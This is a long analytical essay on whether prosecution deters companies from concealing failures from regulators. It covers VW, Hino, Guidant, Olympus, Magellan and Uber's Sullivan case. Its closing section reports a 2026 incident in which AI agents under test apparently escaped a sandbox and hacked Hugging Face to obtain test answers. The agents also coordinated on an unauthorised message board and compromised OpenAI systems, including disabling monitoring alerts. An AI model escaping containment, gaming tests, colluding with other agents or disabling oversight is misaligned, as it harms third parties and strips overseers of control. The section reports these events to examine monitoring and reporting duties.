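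Martin Winterkorn, VW's chief executive until September 2015, has not been convicted. US prosecutors charged him in 2018 but cannot bring him to trial. German prosecutors allege that he knew about the software by May 2014, and he denies any responsibility. His German trial began in September 2024 but stopped after a few days because he had an accident. The court has since provisionally halted the case because he is unfit to stand trial (Knauth 2026, *VW-Dieselskandal*), and it is unclear whether it will resume.

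A fifth large trial opened in Braunschweig on 24 November 2026 against six more former managers and employees. They are accused, among other things, of failing to stop production and sales although they knew about the software. The court has scheduled more than 150 hearings, the last of them in December 2028, according to Knauth's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen* (2026). That would be 22 years after the first engineers objected. A verdict that might come after a manager retires is unlikely to do much to deter him from lying to a regulator.

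### Did other manufacturers take the hint?

Two other manufacturers were already cheating on US emissions rules when VW got caught. Their cases are therefore better evidence about whether a scandal makes a company stop and confess than about whether it discourages companies from starting.

| | Fiat Chrysler's US company | Hino |
|---|---|---|
| Products | More than 100,000 diesel Jeeps and Ram pickups, model years 2014 to 2016 | More than 105,000 truck engines, imported from 2010 to 2022 |
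| Method | Adjusted the pollution controls to work better in tests than on the road | Altered or invented test data |
| Guilty plea | 2022 | 2025 |
| Criminal penalties, including forfeited proceeds | About $300 million | About $1.6 billion |

Fiat Chrysler did not come forward. In September 2015, days after accusing VW, the EPA told manufacturers that it would start testing cars in less predictable ways, and this testing exposed the Jeeps and Rams. Fiat Chrysler kept selling them for months after VW's admission, and the EPA publicly accused it in January 2017. According to the Justice Department, the company had also misled regulators in meetings and in written answers. The West Virginia researchers also tested five Fiat Chrysler vehicles, as Besch, Chalagalla and Carder described in *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*. Average NOx emissions on their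 road routes were 3 to 20 times the standard, according to West Virginia University (2017), but the EPA had already accused the company by then.

Hino, a Japanese truck maker controlled by Toyota, is the more discouraging example. Prosecutors found that it submitted false applications to US regulators from 2010 to 2019, continuing for about four years after VW's admission and two years after VW's guilty plea. In 2016, in response to a scandal at Mitsubishi Motors, Japan's transport ministry asked manufacturers to check their own testing for misconduct. Hino gave the ministry a false answer, according to a committee of outside experts that the company later appointed.

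Hino eventually did more than the other two to expose its own misconduct. It stopped making trucks in North America at the end of 2020 because of problems with its engine certification, had lawyers investigate, and announced in March 2022 that it had falsified data in Japan. It is unclear how much of this was voluntary, because US prosecutors were also investigating its engines. VW's case may have been part of the reason Hino's false applications stopped in 2019, but there is no evidence for that.

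These two cases can't show that VW's punishment deterred nobody, because a manufacturer that quietly removed its own cheating software in late 2015 would not appear in any court record. But both companies had good reason to be afraid and still kept quiet, and Hino lied when asked directly. VW's being caught may have mattered less to them than their own chances of getting away with it.

### Testing or the threat of prison?

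The chronology supports the view that independent testing ended the fraud. VW's crimes carried prison terms from the beginning, yet its managers went ahead for nine years. Then a university team with a small grant and three cars found the discrepancy, a regulator with its own laboratory refused to accept bad explanations, and VW confessed within eighteen months. There was no public criminal case until after the confession. In WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), Daniel Carder, who ran the university's emissions centre, said the study showed how "data-driven, independent research can have real-world impact". The EPA later caught Fiat Chrysler with its new tests.

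Prosecutors can fairly reply that the tests proved only that the cars were dirty, not who had known or that managers had ordered engineers to destroy a document in 2012. Those facts came out because prosecution made insiders talk. Liang cooperated in return for a chance of a shorter sentence, and VW, hoping for a smaller fine, interviewed hundreds of witnesses and gave prosecutors facts about the people involved. But nearly all of this cooperation came after VW had confessed, so it helped to explain and punish the fraud but did not uncover it.

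The exception is the employee who ignored the script on 19 August 2015. We don't know why he did it. He may have been afraid of lying to a government official, in which case the law deterred him as intended, or he may have had enough. Schmidt kept to the company's line in a similar meeting two weeks earlier and went to prison for it.

I think testing deserves most of the credit for ending the fraud, but regulators of other products may not be able to rely on it. Outsiders could rent a Jetta and measure its emissions on the road. They couldn't have reproduced what Cruise's car did at Fifth and Market Streets, so the regulator needed the company's own video. When outsiders can't reproduce a failure, an employee unwilling to lie may be the only independent source, and the threat of prosecution matters more.

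## Medical device makers convicted of not reporting malfunctions

When an implanted heart device fails, the patient's family may learn only that his heart stopped, while the manufacturer can open the device to find the fault and may have seen it in other patients. US law therefore requires makers of medical devices to report failures to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and a maker that keeps selling a device after failing to report on it commits a crime. Of the older reporting duties, this one most resembles what some states now require of AI developers. The manufacturers' duty dates from a 1984 regulation, according to the FDA's *Medical Devices; Medical Device Reporting* (2005). Prosecutors have won convictions against Guidant, Olympus and Magellan Diagnostics for breaking these rules.

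### What a maker must report, and when

The Code of Federal Regulations' *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* currently gives a device maker 30 calendar days to report after it learns, from any source, that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The maker must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if the same fault would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the maker needs to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public, according to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*.

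The European Union sets stricter deadlines. Device makers there have two days to report a serious public health threat, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents, according to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, a comparison of five regulators.

The definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) rule out several excuses that companies in other industries have used:

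- The 30 days start when any employee learns of the event, even if the people who write the reports don't know about it.
- The maker must investigate the cause and report whatever it could find out by testing the device or contacting the hospital. If it learns more later, it must send a supplementary report.
- The maker can decide that an event is not reportable if someone qualified to make a medical judgment, such as a doctor or biomedical engineer, could reasonably conclude that the device was not to blame. It must keep the information behind that decision on file, where FDA staff can read and copy it.

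The lawyers who decided that an incident involving a pedestrian was not a "collision" would have had a harder time defending that decision under these rules. The rules also make honest reporting a little less risky, because a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused the harm. A maker can report an injury and later dispute the cause in court.

Makers must also tell the FDA within ten days about a "correction", a change to a device already on the market to reduce a health risk. The Code of Federal Regulations exempts changes that only improve a device's performance or quality, so a maker that wants to avoid attention has a reason to describe a safety fix as an improvement.

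### Why prosecutors need not prove intent

Food and drug law makes it easier to prosecute a company that files nothing. If a maker has not filed a required report, the device counts as "misbranded", a term that usually refers to a bad label, and shipping a misbranded device across state lines is a crime. The U.S. Code separately prohibits failing to file the report and filing one that is false or misleading in a material respect.

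The basic offence is a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year in prison, and the U.S. Code specifies no state of mind for it. Prosecutors must prove that the maker did not file a required report and that it shipped the device. If they also prove intent to defraud or mislead, the offence becomes a felony with a maximum of three years.

The FDA has to prove more to impose a civil penalty for a missing report than prosecutors do to win a misdemeanor conviction. It must show that the failure was a significant or knowing departure from the rules or that it posed a risk to public health. The statute caps these penalties at $15,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding, which are small sums for a large manufacturer.

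Under the Park doctrine, named after a 1975 Supreme Court case, an executive can be guilty of a violation without knowing about it. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with 874 stores and about 36,000 employees, and rodents had contaminated food in one of its warehouses. The Court held that an executive could be convicted if he had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and failed to do so (Kelley Drye, *Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine*). An executive can argue in his defense that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

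In an earlier case, in 1943, the Court upheld the conviction of a company's head who had no personal knowledge of the violation, although the company itself was not convicted, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. In practice, however, prosecutors rarely use the doctrine to seek prison terms, the law firm Cadwalader noted in *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine in the Wake of DeCoster* (2017).

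### Guidant: a safety fix called a "Product Update"

Guidant made implantable defibrillators, which monitor the heart and shock it back into rhythm. According to the Justice Department's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Charged in Failure to Report Defibrillator Safety Problems*, the company learned in 2002 that its Ventak Prizm 2 model could short-circuit and fail to deliver the shock. It changed the design that November to fix the fault. In August 2003 it told the FDA that the changes did not affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

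In early 2004 Guidant found a similar fault in another model, the Contak Renewal. A patient in Spain whose Renewal had short-circuited died that July. Guidant knew by then that its instructions to doctors for dealing with a short circuit were wrong, and it sent new ones by overnight delivery under the title "Product Update". The new instructions were a correction because they were meant to reduce a health risk, but Guidant did not notify the FDA.

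The Justice Department's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Sentenced for Failure to Report Defibrillator Safety Problems* adds that Guidant stopped shipping the faulty Renewal defibrillators but let doctors keep implanting hundreds that it had already shipped. It instructed its sales staff to tell doctors that "nothing was broken". Guidant publicly disclosed the defect in June 2005, after ten months and three deaths.

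Guidant pleaded guilty to two misdemeanours, one for the false statement in 2003 and one for failing to give notice about the Renewal. Judge Donovan Frank at first rejected the plea deal, partly because it did not put the company on probation, according to KFF Health News' *Judge Orders Guidant To Pay $296 Million Fine For Withholding Information*. The sentence he imposed in January 2011 allowed probation officers to inspect the company's records without warning.

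### Olympus: the missing updates

Olympus makes duodenoscopes, reusable flexible tubes that doctors pass down a patient's throat into the small intestine. In 2012, about 22 patients at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and eight at two French hospitals caught infections connected to one of its models. That summer, Olympus received a report on the Dutch infections from an independent expert at Delft University of Technology. He had found cracks and crevices in the tip that could harbour bacteria and were very hard to clean, and he recommended an immediate investigation of all such scopes.

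Olympus never told the FDA about five of the French infections. It filed initial reports for the other two hospitals but not the required supplements, so the FDA knew about the Dutch infections but not that an expert had blamed the scope's design. According to the Justice Department's *Olympus Medical Systems Corporation, Former Senior Executive Plead Guilty to Distributing Endoscopes*, the company shipped hundreds of the scopes in the United States between August 2012 and October 2014, making a gross profit of about $33 million.

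Olympus did not warn American hospitals until 2015, after outbreaks in Seattle, Pittsburgh and Los Angeles, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Olympus settles federal scope investigation for $85M*. Earlier reports might not have prevented those outbreaks, but the FDA would have had the expert's findings more than two years sooner.

Olympus's missing supplements resemble Cruise's empty ten-day update, but prosecutors could charge Olympus for not filing them because it was illegal to ship the scopes without them.

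### Magellan: a test that gave the wrong number

Magellan Diagnostics made LeadCare devices, which measure lead in blood. LeadCare II accounted for more than half of all blood lead tests in the United States from 2013 to 2017. Magellan learned in June 2013 that another model, LeadCare Ultra, could give falsely low results for blood drawn from a vein. It started selling LeadCare Ultra that December without disclosing the fault.

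Customers discovered the problem for themselves in August 2014. Magellan then had 30 days to file a report but did not, according to the Justice Department's *Magellan Diagnostics Sentenced for Concealing Malfunction in Lead Testing Devices*. In November it wrote to advise customers to wait 24 hours before testing a sample, which contradicted the instructions the FDA had approved. It first told the FDA about this in April 2015. Its tests in 2013 had also found the fault in LeadCare II, its best-selling device, but it kept that from the FDA until November 2016.

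In 2017 the FDA asked when Magellan had first discovered the malfunction. A company representative said it was after customers complained in late 2014, and Magellan followed up with a timeline that left out its 2013 studies, according to the Justice Department's *Magellan Diagnostics Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $42 Million*. Prosecutors estimated that tens of thousands of children and other patients received results that were too low.

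Both Magellan and Guidant sent customers advice for working around a fault before they reported it to the regulator. A doctor who receives such advice can protect her own patients but can't see how many other clinics have the same problem.

### The sentences

| | Guidant | Olympus | Magellan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentenced | 2011 | 2018 | 2024 |
| Company's guilty plea | A false report and a missing notice of a correction | Three counts of shipping misbranded devices | Two counts of shipping misbranded devices, with felony fraud charges deferred |
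| Company's payment | $254.0 million fine and $42.1 million forfeiture | $80 million fine and $5 million forfeiture | $21.8 million fine, $10.9 million forfeiture and at least $9.3 million for patients |
| Supervision | Three years' probation | Three years of checks by an outside reporting expert | Deferred prosecution agreement |
| Individuals | No charges announced | Former head of quality: one year's probation and a $5,000 fine | Three former executives: home detention and fines of $600 to $20,000 |

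The penalties were large for reporting offences. Olympus paid over 2.5 times its gross profit on the misbranded scopes, whereas Boeing's 2021 fine only equalled the amount it had saved.

The individuals convicted received light sentences. Hisao Yabe, Olympus's top regulatory official, admitted that he knew a supplement was due. His penalty, reported in Informa Pharma Intelligence's *Adverse-Event Reporting Failure Leads To Guilty Plea For Olympus, Exec*, was probably smaller than his legal fees would have been. Magellan's former chief executive, Amy Winslow, and its former chief operating officer pleaded guilty to felonies carrying up to three years in prison. Its former head of regulatory affairs admitted making false statements, which carries up to five. Insurance Journal reported that prosecutors had agreed to recommend a year and a day in prison for Winslow, but the judge sentenced her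 to a year of home detention, according to the Justice Department's *Three Former Executives for Magellan Diagnostics Sentenced for False Statements*.

Prosecutors had evidence of personal involvement in all four of these convictions, so they did not need the Park doctrine. Magellan's chief executive has a felony conviction for conduct in her job, while the company has only two misdemeanour convictions and a deferred fraud charge.

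### Did makers report more honestly afterwards?

The timing of the three cases is discouraging. In the Justice Department's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Pleads Guilty for Not Reporting Defibrillator Safety Problems*, from April 2010, a senior official called the plea "an important wake up call". Olympus withheld its infection reports in 2012, and in 2013 Magellan started selling a test it knew to be faulty. The warning may have led other makers to file reports they would otherwise have skipped, but nobody would have announced that.

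After the Olympus plea, the law firm Skadden (2018) told device makers that prosecutors did not regard reporting duties as technicalities, and advised them to involve their legal departments early. Monthly reports to the FDA rose from about 65,000 in 2016 to 115,000 in 2020. The increase could reflect more candid reporting, but it could equally reflect more devices or more failures.

The best evidence on the industry's behaviour is a study in the medical journal BMJ. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined all 4.4 million first reports that manufacturers sent to the FDA's public database between September 2019 and December 2022. It compared the date the manufacturer said it had learned of each event with the date the FDA received the report.

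| Time from the maker's notice to the FDA's receipt | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Missing or impossible dates | 685,094 | 15.5% |

About 600,000 reports, or 16 percent of those with valid dates, definitely missed the deadline. They included 1,004 reports of deaths. BMJ Group's press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, put the number of late reports at over 1.2 million, which is misleading because it includes the reports without usable dates, many of which may have been on time.

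Makers seem to have given some priority to the worst events, since about 7 percent of death reports were late, compared with 14 percent of malfunction reports. But 22.4 percent of reports on high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9 percent for low-risk ones. Complicated devices may take longer to investigate, though the rules let makers file first and send a supplement later.

Becton Dickinson (25.2 percent), Medtronic (19.5 percent) and Dentsply (10.1 percent) sent more than half of the late reports, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025). MedTech Dive also listed Boston Scientific, which bought Guidant in 2006, among the makers with the most late reports. That is weak evidence about the effect of Guidant's conviction, because Boston Scientific is a very large company and the ranking isn't adjusted for company size.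 There seems to be no published comparison of the reports any of the three convicted companies filed before and after conviction.

Late reports often arrived in batches, as Tesla's did. The late reports for one glucose monitor, 7 percent of the total, all reached the FDA in the month its maker recalled it. Alexander Everhart, the lead author, said in AHCJ's *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025) that some makers might be holding back information, though "maybe not in a nefarious way". Becton Dickinson said its late reports followed an inspection in March 2020, after which it searched two million old service records for events it should have reported.

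If that is right, one inspection led to roughly 150,000 reports, and the FDA learned far more from it than from any prosecution described here. It would also mean that the company's records held reportable events for up to two years before anyone looked.

The study probably understates the problem because it omits events that makers never reported and relies on makers' own dates for the rest. A company that lied about when it learned of a fault, as Magellan did in 2017, could make a late report appear on time.

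Everhart and colleagues recommended more warning letters and follow-up enforcement, including prosecution. They argued that weak enforcement may lead makers to expect the FDA to tolerate late reports. Prosecutors bring few cases. TRAC's *Prohibited acts*, a tally of federal cases, counted 32 prosecutions by May in fiscal year 2026 for all food and drug offences, including those involving food, medicines and cosmetics as well as devices.

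I think the rarity of prosecution explains the late reports better than any weakness in the law. Most makers file on time, so the deadline is achievable. But a maker that misses it thousands of times can reasonably expect nothing worse than a letter, unless patients die and somebody finds documents showing that managers knew. The threat of prosecution may well discourage the worst concealment but do little about ordinary delay.

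The FDA's electronic form accepts a report without the date the maker learned of the event, and without that date the agency can't tell whether the report met the deadline. The FDA could fix part of the problem cheaply, and without prosecutions, by making the date compulsory, as the researchers suggested. More inspections would require staff, and the government laid off about 180 people from the FDA's device centre in February 2025, though it later rehired some.

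### How far the comparison with AI goes

The reporting rules already apply to software that is itself a medical device. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found only 215 reports for such products between 2015 and 2019, out of 5.1 million for all devices. The count misses some software faults, and there were fewer of these products than of pumps or implants. Software can also fail without anyone noticing. A short-circuited defibrillator leaves physical evidence, but a LeadCare test displayed a wrong number that looked like any other result. An AI model's mistake may be just as hard to recognise.

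AI developers also resemble device makers in holding most of the evidence of malfunctions. Guidant's case is particularly relevant because a developer can change a model on its own servers overnight and describe the change as routine. A duty to report safety fixes as well as accidents would catch some incidents that the developer had quietly fixed. The rule would need to distinguish clearly between safety fixes and ordinary improvements, since Guidant misrepresented which of the two its changes were.

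The comparison between devices and AI is weaker on what has to be reported. A device has a label and specifications, and a malfunction is a failure to meet them or to perform as intended. A general-purpose model has no comparable list of intended uses, so it is often unclear whether a strange answer is a malfunction. This question doesn't arise under California's SB 53 because the law covers a much narrower set of events. Reports can be inaccurate even when the definition is settled, and MedTech Dive noted that device makers often classify patient deaths as injuries or malfunctions.

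The FDA also has powers and sources of information that a new AI regulator would lack. It approves or clears many devices before sale, inspects factories and has its own criminal investigators, who worked on all three cases. Hospitals must report deaths linked to a device directly to the FDA within ten working days, so a hospital's report can expose a manufacturer that hides a death. Manufacturers still submit more than 95 percent of reports, but doctors and laboratories noticed the infections and the low lead readings, and the companies could not count on them to stay silent.

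## Uber: the security chief convicted of hiding a data breach

A jury convicted Uber's chief security officer, Joe Sullivan, but Uber itself, unlike the device makers, was not prosecuted. Hackers stole data on about 57 million Uber users in 2016, and Sullivan hid the theft from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which was already investigating an earlier breach. He was probably the first security executive to face criminal charges for mishandling a data breach, according to Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023).

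### The question the FTC had already asked

In 2014 a hacker found a login key to Uber's cloud storage in code that an employee had accidentally published, and used it to reach data on about 50,000 drivers. Uber notified the FTC, which opened an investigation. In May 2015 the agency sent Uber written questions about "any Breach or suspected breach", including when Uber learned of it, what data the intruder took and whom Uber told. According to facts Uber later admitted to the Justice Department, the questions covered the period from January 2014 until Uber had fully complied with the demand.

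Uber therefore had to tell the FTC about new breaches as well as the old one, and Sullivan's lawyers did not dispute this on appeal. If the FTC had asked only about the 2014 breach, Uber's lawyers would have had much more room to argue that the company could stay silent about the next one.

Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, joined Uber in April 2015. On 4 November 2016 he testified to the FTC under oath about how Uber stored and encrypted its data. Ten days later he got an anonymous email from someone who had copied Uber's database. The hackers had used stolen credentials to get into Uber's private code, found another storage key there, and downloaded an unencrypted copy of names, contact details and about 600,000 driver's license numbers.

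Uber's security team shut the hackers out within hours. Sullivan told his staff to keep the breach secret. He told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out", according to the Justice Department's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*, and wrote that it would "play very badly" given what Uber had told the FTC.

### A ransom paid as a bug bounty

Many technology companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outside researchers who find and report security flaws. The hackers demanded at least $100,000, and Uber paid them that sum through its own programme. Craig Clark, a lawyer on Sullivan's team, testified that Sullivan had asked him how they could fit the breach into the programme. The payment differed from an ordinary bounty in several ways:

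- Uber rarely paid a bounty of more than $10,000.
- Uber's published policy described using a storage key to copy user data as "not cool".
- The policy let researchers publicise a flaw once Uber had fixed it, but the hackers had to sign nondisclosure agreements that barred them from ever revealing the breach.
- The agreements stated that the hackers "did not take or store any data". Clark testified that he told Sullivan this was wrong, and that Sullivan answered that the sentence would stay.
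- Uber paid before it knew who the hackers were. They first signed under false names, and signed again with their real ones after Uber tracked them down in January 2017.

Meanwhile, Uber was still answering the FTC's questions. In December 2016 an in-house lawyer sent Sullivan draft answers stating that Uber had encrypted all new database backups since August 2014. The stolen copy proved this false, but Sullivan did not correct it, and Uber submitted the answers. The following April, Uber asked the FTC to close its investigation, in a letter that Sullivan approved with the words "looks ok to me". In August 2017 the agency announced a proposed settlement that did not mention the second breach, because the agency still did not know about it.

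The secret came out because Uber changed its chief executive. Dara Khosrowshahi took over in 2017 and asked for a briefing on the breach. Sullivan's staff wrote a summary stating that the hackers had obtained Uber's data, but the version Sullivan sent Khosrowshahi omitted this. Uber investigated further, and in November it fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach on the same day.

### Two felonies

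In October 2022 a San Francisco jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of misprision of a felony, which together carried up to eight years in prison (Fortune, 2022). Prosecutors had also charged him with wire fraud but dropped those counts before the trial.

Misprision means knowing about a felony and concealing it from the authorities. The felony here was the hackers' break-in, so Sullivan's crime was hiding an offence against his own employer. This charge would rarely fit a car crash or a faulty AI model, because such failures don't usually result from a felony. Obstruction could fit, but that charge, the more serious of the two, depended on the FTC already investigating Uber when the hackers contacted the company.

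### Why the defence failed

In their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Sullivan's lawyers Swaminathan, Waldman and Cariello (2026) told the Supreme Court that he had been doing his job. They argued that the bounty programme was lawful, that chief executive Travis Kalanick had approved the payment, and that 31 other employees had known of the incident. In-house lawyers were responsible for deciding what to disclose, and none of them suggested telling the FTC. The hackers had agreed to delete the data, and it never spread further. The lawyers also stressed that Sullivan had not lied to the FTC himself.

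The Ninth Circuit upheld both convictions in March 2025 and issued an amended opinion that November. In *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan*, Judge McKeown (2025) explained that permission to enter a computer counts only if the owner gives it before the entry. If companies could grant it afterwards, hackers could steal data and then demand that the victim declare the theft legal. A company could also retroactively withdraw permission from an honest researcher, making lawful work a crime.

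Sullivan also argued that, even if the law was against him, he had sincerely believed the agreement made the break-in legal. The court noted that an agreement meant to do that would have described the theft accurately, and that a year later he was still calling the hackers "unauthorized". He had also helped prosecute a hacking case earlier in his career, so he knew that hacking was a felony.

The argument about legal advice was weaker still. Sullivan did not tell Uber's general counsel about the breach, though he told colleagues that he had. Swaminathan and colleagues maintain that two in-house lawyers knew, including the one who managed the FTC case. But Uber admitted to prosecutors that the lawyers handling that case had been unaware of the breach. Uber was trying to avoid prosecution when it signed that statement, so its account is not neutral. Even if Sullivan's version is right, a lawyer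 who knew about the breach and said nothing had not advised him that silence was legal.

Sullivan's strongest legal argument was that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything. Safavian, the official on the golf trip, had won his appeal with a similar argument. The court did not decide whether obstruction by silence requires such a duty. It reasoned that Uber had one, and that anyone who willfully causes a company to break its duty is also guilty. The same principle applies to other federal crimes, so an employee who never signs a report can be liable for keeping a fact out of it.

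The last dispute was about the jury instructions. Sullivan argued that jurors should have been required to find a "nexus", meaning that his actions were likely to obstruct the FTC's proceeding and that he knew this. The government came to agree that the law requires a nexus, but argued that the instructions had already implied it. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (*Order List*, 2026), which leaves the conviction in place without endorsing the Ninth Circuit's reasoning. In opposing review, the government predicted that judges might give juries more specific instructions in future (Sauer, Duva and Laing, *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, 2026). Such instructions could help an employee whose secrecy had only a loose connection to an investigation, but they would probably not have helped Sullivan, who had reviewed Uber's answers to the FTC.

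### Probation, with a warning

Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but in May 2023 Judge William Orrick sentenced Sullivan to three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine. The sentence was far lighter than those of the two VW employees imprisoned in the United States, though Forkner, the Boeing pilot, was acquitted.

Orrick told Sullivan that he "got a break" because the case was the first of its kind, according to The Record's *Ex-Uber CSO given three-year probation sentence, avoids prison after guilty verdict*. He warned that he would imprison the next such defendant even if that person "had the character of Pope Francis". He called Kalanick "at least as culpable as Mr. Sullivan" and asked why Kalanick faced no charges. The prosecutor declined to answer.

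Kalanick's case weakens the warning. A security chief can conclude that hiding a breach may end his career, but a chief executive who approves the payment may reasonably expect someone below him to take the blame.

Sullivan's lawyers point out that Orrick also called the bounty "a very successful effort" that had contained the breach. Prosecutors answered that Orrick was only observing that the cover-up had worked. The payment may well have protected users, but Uber could have paid the hackers and also told the FTC.

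### What Uber gained by disclosing

Uber signed a non-prosecution agreement in July 2022. It accepted responsibility for what its employees had done and agreed to help prosecutors with their case against Sullivan, but paid no criminal fine and got no outside monitor. Prosecutors gave several reasons for the agreement, including that Uber's new managers had voluntarily disclosed the breach, strengthened its compliance staff and cooperated fully.

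Cruise and Boeing got no credit for self-disclosure, and both had to pay criminal fines. Uber's treatment is therefore good evidence that coming forward can lead to more lenient treatment, even a year late. The FTC still replaced its proposed settlement with a stricter one, which required Uber to report future breaches and have outsiders assess its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Uber also paid $148 million to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia.

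Khosrowshahi had much less to lose by disclosing than Sullivan did. He had joined Uber after the breach and could fire the people who had hidden it. Sullivan would have had to tell the FTC, days after testifying about Uber's security, that hackers had broken in again in much the same way. Cruise, too, corrected its original report only after pressure from people who had not written it. A company may be more likely to correct a false account if someone with no stake in that account has to review it.

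The deal may also have made employees more wary of their employers. Uber earned leniency partly by helping to convict its former security chief, so an employee who learns of a cover-up has a reason to hire a lawyer before speaking to the company's lawyers.

### How other security chiefs reacted

Orrick received 186 letters about the case, at least one signed by more than 50 chief information security officers. Some of the writers feared going to prison for doing their jobs. Orrick doubted they understood the facts, and the prosecutor told him that Sullivan had misled them.

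Sullivan's lawyer, arguing for a lighter sentence, told the court that the case had pushed companies to "err on the side of disclosure". The claim helped his client because it implied that the conviction had already changed how companies behaved. In a later survey reported by Security Magazine, 49 percent of respondents thought that the possibility of prosecution would make security staff more accountable, and 15 percent thought it would deter people from becoming security chiefs. These are predictions about other people and do not show that anyone turned down a job.

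There is better evidence that security chiefs sought protection for themselves:

- **Company insurance.** Directors' and officers' insurance pays legal costs when someone sues a company's leaders. In a survey of 100 leaders, Gartner's *Are U.S. Organizations Insuring Against CISO Liability Risk?* found that 40 percent had this cover. Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Execs Get Insurance, Legal Counsel Perks Amid Higher Risks* (2025) reported a rise from 40 to 70 percent in a single year, using a different survey.
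- **Personal insurance.** The security company Panaseer interviewed 400 security leaders in the US and UK, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISOs Turn to Indemnity Insurance as Breach Pressure Mounts*. It found that 72 percent were taking out personal cover and another 20 percent were looking into it. A survey described by Socket, another security company, put the share with personal liability insurance at only about 22 percent in public companies, so Panaseer's figure may include many people who had not yet bought any.
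- **Indemnity.** Some companies promise to cover an executive's legal costs and losses. At smaller companies, 47 percent of security chiefs said they had no such promise, according to BetaNews' *CISO budgets increase with identity and data protection top priorities*.
- **Paperwork.** In Gartner's *How are U.S. CISOs Addressing Liability Risk?*, 60 of 100 respondents said they were documenting who does what after an incident, to protect themselves.

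The Uber case is not the only cause of this. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, brought a civil case against the software company SolarWinds and its security chief, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cases of Ex-Uber Officer, SolarWinds Offer Data Security Lessons* (2026). One of Gartner's respondents named that case as the reason for concern.

None of these figures measures whether companies reported more breaches or how many security chiefs quit. According to Bloomberg Law's article, pay for security chiefs rose by 6.7 percent in 2025, down from 8.4 percent the year before. That is weak evidence against a wave of resignations, which would normally push pay up faster, but companies may also have been hiring fewer security chiefs.

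Better paperwork does not necessarily lead to more honest reports either. Sullivan's team kept a detailed log of the 2016 breach, and prosecutors used it to show that he knew how the news would look to the FTC. Independent legal advice, which one in five security chiefs now get through their employer, may be a more useful protection. A lawyer who works for the executive can tell him to report a breach even when the company would prefer that he did not.

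## OpenAI: the 2026 loss-of-control incidents and California's reporting law

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and hacked another company. OpenAI announced the incident itself, although California's new reporting law for AI developers apparently did not require it to tell the state. In November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled the public about its safety practices. The suit is civil and its claims are unproven. Nobody has established that OpenAI lied to a regulator, and no criminal charge over its reporting is known.

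Unlike Cruise, which broke a rule that set out what it had to report and when, OpenAI was subject to almost no such rule. Its case is therefore about how much a developer tells the authorities when disclosure is mostly voluntary.

### The break-in

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. It ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment that should have no connection to outside systems.

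OpenAI deliberately omits from its experimental models some of the protections it builds into its public ones, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the California Attorney General's Office filed to open the November lawsuit. That makes some sense when testing what a model can do, since testers learn little about the hacking skill of a model that refuses to hack. But the developer then depends heavily on the sandbox and on monitoring, and both failed in July.

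The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face found no effect on its customers' other models, datasets or applications.

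METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). People had at first thought that one or two agents were responsible. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Bonta also counts hundreds of agents but says the attack lasted two and a half days.

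The agents also compromised OpenAI's own systems, and Bonta alleges that they gained administrator-level access to critical ones. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

Cruise knew about the dragging before any regulator did, but OpenAI learned of its own failure from the victim, Hugging Face. If Hugging Face had been less alert, OpenAI might have had nothing to report for weeks. METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). Developers cannot report incidents that their monitoring misses, even if they face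 punishment for false reports.

### What OpenAI published, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI announces an "unprecedented cyber incident" |
| By mid-August | OpenAI adds to its account, including that agents made limited use of four accounts on outside services |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish an independent assessment |
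| September | Bonta announces an investigation |
| 25 September | OpenAI announces a pause in training its most capable models, which ends on 1 October |
| 30 September | Bonta serves a subpoena on OpenAI |
| Early October | OpenAI reports that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring |
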